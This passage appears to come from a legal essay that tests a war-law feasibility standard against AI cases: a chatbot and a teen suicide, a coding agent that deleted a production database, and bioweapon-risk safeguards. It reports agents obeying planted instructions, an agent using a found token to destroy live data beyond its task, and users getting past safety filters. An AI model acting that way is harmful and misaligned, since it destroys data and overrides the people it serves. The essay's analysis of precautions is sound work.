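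Reading more has its own risks. An agent that searches a colleague's emails for dangers invades that person's privacy, and it may find misleading instructions. Lia and Dipta planted messages in which someone other than the user asked for a change to the task. In their hardest setting, agents that read such a message obeyed it 46% of the time. Stronger models tended to encounter more of these messages.

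Asking a person takes much more effort than reading a record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and links 80 of them to users who had let the agent act without approval because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, warn that commercial agents' reliance on user approval creates a high risk of this kind of fatigue. A rule requiring confirmation of every action could therefore leave outsiders with less protection, because users would stop reading the requests.

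An agent can use a quick check to decide which actions to ask the user about. Suppose it plans 1,010 actions, of which 10 would harm someone. If it asks about all of them and each answer takes 30 seconds, the user spends more than eight hours answering. Now suppose it first reviews the records and flags 90% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones, roughly the rates at which the DeepSeek models answered "stop" when they could reason first. It would then ask 109 questions, which would take about 55 minutes to answer. Nine of them would concern harmful actions, and the agent would carry out the remaining harmful action without asking.

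A workable duty would treat reading records differently from asking people. Reading a relevant record that the agent already has permission to open is nearly always feasible, so a developer or deployer should need a good reason if the agent doesn't do it. Human attention is scarce, so an agent could save its questions for irreversible actions and for doubts that the records can't resolve, much as a commander may save precise weapons for the attacks that need them most.

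## Three civilian AI cases judged by the feasibility standard

A check that takes an AI agent only a few seconds is easy to call feasible. Precautions that delay a product's release or make it less useful or profitable are harder to judge. In war, commanders may weigh comparable losses as military considerations. AI companies have no military considerations, so a civilian rule needs a substitute for them.

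### What replaces military considerations

The candidates are the company's profit, the benefit to its users, and the benefit to the public. The choice can decide a case. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year to run and wrongly blocks some harmless requests. Annoyed customers leave, which costs the company $20 million in profit. The customers lose only about $3 million in value, because most of them get similar help from a competitor. The safeguard prevents $4 million in harm a year.

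If lost profit counts, the safeguard costs $22 million, more than five times its benefit, and the company could omit it even under a gross disproportion test that required spending up to three times the benefit. If only the running cost and the users' loss count, the safeguard costs $5 million and the company must adopt it.

Profit is the worst of the three candidates. Much of what the company loses in this example goes to its competitors, so society loses far less than the company does. Counting profit would also impose the weakest duty on the company that earns the most from the dangerous feature.

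Users' benefit is a better measure, but users and victims are often different people, and one person's convenience is a poor reason to endanger another. Public benefit avoids that problem but is easy to exaggerate, since a developer could oppose almost any safeguard by citing future cures for disease. The law of armed conflict limits similar exaggeration because its rule of proportionality counts only a "concrete and direct" military advantage. A general therefore cannot justify civilian deaths by pointing to the peace that victory might bring.

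A civilian rule could likewise count only the benefits that a particular precaution would take away. For a filter on biology questions, that would be the help that blocked users lose, not everything AI might do for medicine. The best replacement is therefore the cost of the precaution plus the specific benefits that users and the public would lose because of it.

### Whether a rule made for war belongs in peacetime

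A more basic objection is that the law of armed conflict tolerates civilian deaths for reasons that do not exist in peace. A state under attack may have no way to defend itself without endangering civilians, and states would not obey a law that made fighting impossible, whereas a company can choose not to sell a chatbot.

The usual reply is that civilian law also permits dangerous activities because they are useful. Roughly 1,600 people a year die on British roads, but Parliament has not banned cars. Mines, power stations and vaccines also cause some deaths that nobody can fully prevent.

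This reply justifies borrowing the duty to take precautions, but not the tolerance for civilian harm that accompanies it in war. A commander may lawfully bomb a factory knowing that the family next door will probably die. Civilian law lets drivers impose a small risk on everyone, but it does not let a haulage company knowingly run over a particular family to make a valuable delivery. A civilian version of Article 57 therefore needs a much lower limit on the harm allowed to remain after precautions are taken.

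### A chatbot and a vulnerable user

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. The family alleges that by January 2025 it was discussing methods of suicide with him, and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that they accuse the company of design choices that put engagement before safety.

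OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the suit, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards (*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). It also said the family had quoted selectively from his chats, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal (PC Gamer). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

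Neither account is a court's finding, so any judgement about the case is conditional. Several precautions were at least technically possible:

| Precaution | Main cost | Risk that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to discuss methods once a user shows signs of danger | Some harmless questions go unanswered | The user can look elsewhere |
| Restrict the conversation after repeated flags | A distressed person may feel abandoned | The user can open a new account |
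| Alert a parent or a trained reviewer | Loss of privacy, and false alarms | The adult may not respond, or may be part of the problem |
| Apply stricter settings to all minors | Some adults get them by mistake | Some minors pass as adults |

False alarms are a serious drawback, but their number depends on how the company uses its flags. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot and 500 of them are in serious danger. A detector flags 90% of those 500 and 1% of the others. If the company alerts parents after a single flag, it sends 450 justified alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If it waits for a second flag, and the two are independent, it sends 405 justified alerts and about 100 false ones. Real flags are not independent, because a student writing about *Hamlet* may set off the detector every evening. Even so, 200 flags on one account are much stronger evidence of danger than one.

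The 100 referrals OpenAI cites give its defence limited support. A referral is much like a warning under Article 57, which does not replace the other precautions. One referral roughly every three days also suggests that the software was detecting danger throughout, which makes it hard to argue that the danger never became apparent. OpenAI can fairly reply that a duty to take precautions does not require them to succeed, and that a determined user can get past any safeguard. But that reply concerns the safeguards Adam got around, and does not explain why the flags did not lead to a stronger response.

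After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for when it determines that a teenager may be in distress (Carrier Management (2025)). As with SeaWorld's barriers, it is difficult to call a precaution infeasible when the company introduces it soon after a death. OpenAI could argue that it lacked the time to build these features earlier, but *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad (2025)) reports the lawyers' claim that the company rushed the product to market. If the launch date caused the shortage of time, OpenAI created that shortage itself.

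If the family's account of the flags is accurate, OpenAI breached a feasibility standard. It probably breached the duty of reasonable care too, but negligence law gives the company more defenses. It could point to what other chatbot companies did at the time, and a court might reduce the damages because of Adam's own conduct. The strongest evidence either way would be a record of when each flag appeared and who or what received it. OpenAI should have that record, and a court can order the company to produce it.

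### An agent that deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned a test copy of the system. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

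Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine. The agent decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, and used the token to delete it. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion sent by software took effect immediately. The agent's deletion also made the backups appear to be gone.

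Accounts differ on who was at fault. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder complained that Railway had given no warning that a token made for routine work on web domains could delete live data. Abdelwahab partly agrees, writing that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which to choose. The Daily WTF, a blog about programming mistakes, puts more of the blame on PocketOS for leaving the token where an agent could find it. It adds that even Railway's narrowest token could delete volumes in the environment it covered, so a narrower token might not have saved the database.

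Each party could have taken a precaution, and none of them was expensive:

| Party | Precaution | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Railway, the host | Delay every deletion by 48 hours | Two days of extra storage |
| PocketOS, the deployer | Hide the token from the agent, and keep a backup with another company | Some setup and a storage fee |
| Cursor, the maker of the tool | Require approval before a destructive command | Interruptions for users |
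| Anthropic, the developer of the model | Train the model to check what a volume contains before deleting it | A few seconds for each deletion, besides the training |

All of them also had warning. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 another agent running on Claude deleted an online course platform's database (TechRepublic, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

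The 48-hour delay was the best of these precautions because it works no matter who makes the mistake. Railway had already built it for its website and extended it to software within days of the incident. The delay leaves some risk, since a customer may not notice a deletion for three days, and it doesn't help with irreversible actions such as sending an email.

Railway breached a feasibility standard, and PocketOS probably did too. A reasonable care standard leads to the same result, because the burden of the delay was tiny compared with the harm it could prevent. A feasibility rule would therefore add little to negligence law in a case like this, but it would make a difference if nobody had lost anything. Railway later recovered all the data. If it had done so within a minute, PocketOS would have had almost no loss to sue over, but the missing precaution would still be a breach under a rule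 like Article 57.

Strict liability would guarantee compensation for the car-rental businesses, but the law would first have to decide who pays. PocketOS chose the agent, Cursor and Anthropic built it, and Railway carried out the command. Making PocketOS pay, as the deployer, would be simplest for the rental businesses, which already deal with it and may know nothing about the other companies. PocketOS could then try to recover the money from whoever skipped the cheapest precaution.

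### Releasing a model that might help someone cause mass harm

The same precautions can look adequate or hopeless when nobody knows how large the danger is. Anthropic divides the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two levels. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

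When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it treated the underlying model as CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, from September, reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty".

The best experiment on beginners gives some reassurance, but it tested older models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models without their safety filters. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks,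 compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

The trial could have missed a real effect because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the result as a worst case.

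Work at a computer gave a very different result. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Almost 90% reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Both results can be right, because a model can explain a procedure much more easily than it can teach someone the manual skill to perform it.

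Evidence about experts is more recent and harder to interpret. In one exercise testing Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of the model that Anthropic released in November 2026, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, but none of their plans scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

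#### The precautions, and the one that Anthropic missed

Anthropic took strong precautions when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It gives vetted organisations separate access to a version with fewer biology restrictions. The company also watches for misuse, and in September it said it had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could support biological weapons development (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

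Because of these measures, ordinary users got worse answers about symptoms and laboratory results. In August, Anthropic refined its filter and reduced diverted biology requests by about 85%. A literal duty to do everything possible might have forbidden this change, because the company had already shown that it could block more. If lost benefits to users also count, the change is easy to defend as long as the new filter still stops the dangerous requests, which Anthropic reports it generally does.

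Anthropic's failure to run its biological weapons filters on its platforms for collecting human feedback is much harder to defend. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026, a gap Anthropic disclosed in August. About 50,000 people had access and generated 133 million exchanges, and many of the vendors that hired them could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filter and the record of what it would have caught.

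Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. The company's own teams produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. The low number is reassuring, but it does not excuse the omission. Anthropic already had the filter, and could at least have kept the record on for testers who needed unfiltered answers. The omission plainly breached a feasibility standard, whatever the merits of the public release.

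#### When every precaution is in place

Even if Anthropic had made no such mistake and had taken every available precaution, the remaining risk could still be too high. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the company estimated the chance of a catastrophe from a new weapon. Anthropic put the chance that a given hostile group tries to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade.

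Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the total is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports. That total covers the whole threat, and releasing one model would add only part of it. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, including the chance that a large state makes an attempt.

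Other experts are far more worried. In a survey reported in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and similar harm within five years at 21%. They were answering a broader question, and their definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, so the figure is weak evidence of the biological risk alone.

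Under a feasibility standard, a developer that has taken every possible precaution may release the model wherever the remaining risk falls in this range, whether it is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 50. This is the gap that Dill found in Article 57.

Anthropic considered withholding the model and decided against a delay of weeks or months. A delay to finish a particular safeguard should count as a precaution, but permanent withholding should not. If it did, a feasibility rule would ban every product with any risk, since a company can always choose not to sell. Giving up a product is a decision about whether the activity should happen at all. The law of armed conflict leaves that decision to a separate rule, proportionality, and a civilian law would need one too.

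A sufficiency standard for AI could supply it, but only if the standard limits total harm as well as the risk to each person. Suppose a release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 50 million of the world's 8 billion people. Each person's yearly chance of dying from it is about 1 in 1.6 million, far below the 1 in 10,000 that British regulators treat as the limit for the public. A limit written for factories would therefore allow this release, even though the expected toll is 5,000 deaths a year.

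Strict liability fails here for a different reason. At $10 million per death, the pandemic's 50 million deaths would cost $500 trillion, which no company or insurer could pay. A developer that can lose no more than its own value has little financial reason to care whether a disaster kills one million people or 50 million.

The table assumes that the Raine family's account is accurate and that the limit for a model release is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per decade:

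| Standard | Chatbot | Deleted database | Model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Breach, because the flags led to no stronger response | Breach by the host and probably the deployer | Met by the public release, apart from the contractor gap |
| Reasonable care | Probable breach, perhaps with reduced damages | Breach | Probably met by the public release |
| Sufficiency | Breach if the required level is that no minor in evident danger gets help with methods | Breach if the required level is that every deletion is recoverable | Met if the added risk is 1 in 20,000, not if it is 1 in 50 |
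| Strict liability | OpenAI pays if ChatGPT contributed to the death | The victims are paid, once the law names who owes them | Nothing is due before a disaster, and nobody could pay after one |

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, is an older answer to this kind of uncertainty. It holds that where harm may be serious and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the principle to the risk of human extinction from AI. The paper argues that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI. The paper also acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

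Under the principle, a developer releasing a model could not treat an unclear test as a pass. Anthropic was unsure whether its model had reached CB-2, and that doubt would count in favour of more protection. The trial's failure to find a significant effect would not count as proof of safety.

The best-known criticism comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing is also dangerous. Withholding a model could delay a medicine, and a patient who dies waiting for it also suffers irreversible harm. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which regulators pay special attention to the worst outcomes but still consider the downsides of preventing them.

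Someone can also imagine a tiny chance of disaster from almost anything. If any such chance were enough, the decision would depend on the most alarming story. The principle therefore helps decide who must produce evidence, but it does not set the level of risk at which a developer has to stop. The version that Druzin and colleagues defend binds states, so a legislature would still have to write the rule for companies.

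### A draft rule, and what each repair would cost

The wording below is an illustration, not existing law or any legislator's proposal.

1. *Precautions.* A developer or deployer must take every practically possible measure to prevent serious harm to any person from its AI system. It may omit a measure only if the cost, including benefits that users and the public would lose, is grossly disproportionate to the harm the measure would prevent. Lost profit does not count.
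2. *Minimum measures.* Whatever the cost, it must keep a working means of stopping the system, make deletions recoverable for at least 48 hours, and respond to its own system's warnings of danger to life.
3. *Stop rule.* It must not release or continue to operate a system unless it has shown an independent regulator that the remaining risk is below the level set by law.
4. *Self-created limits.* It may not rely on a lack of time, staff or technical means that it could reasonably have avoided.
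5. *Records.* It must record which measures it considered and why it omitted any of them. If a record is missing, a court may infer that the measure was feasible.
6. *Compensation.* It must compensate people who suffer serious harm from the system, even if it obeyed every other clause.

The first clause requires someone to put a value on a prevented death and on a blocked question. Companies will dispute those values, and the test will still let them omit some measures that would have saved lives.

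Minimum measures go out of date and are sometimes wasteful. A 48-hour delay is a nuisance to a customer who wants leaked private data erased immediately, so the clause would need an exception. A careless agent might learn to use that exception to skip the delay. A company may also treat the list as its whole duty.

The stop rule would keep some safe models off the market because their developers could not prove them safe. Estimates differ 400-fold, so the regulator's choice of method might matter more than the limit itself. Patients and researchers would be among those harmed by every wrong refusal, and developers in countries without the rule might release similar models anyway.

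Under the fourth clause, judges would review launch dates and hiring decisions in hindsight. Small companies would find it hardest to show that they could not have hired more staff. The word "reasonably" limits this problem but also brings back some of the uncertainty of negligence law.

Keeping records costs money and puts privacy at risk. A chatbot company would have to keep some of a distressed teenager's most private conversations to prove that it responded properly, and a thief or a curious employee might read them. Records of how people got past a biology filter could help an attacker. As in the air strike cases, inferring carelessness from missing records could also be unfair to a careful company.

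Compensation without fault would raise prices and insurance premiums, and might drive out small developers whose products do more good than harm. As with Crootof's war torts, the regulator would still have to enforce the precautions separately. After a catastrophe, victims could recover no more under the clause than the company's assets and insurance would cover.
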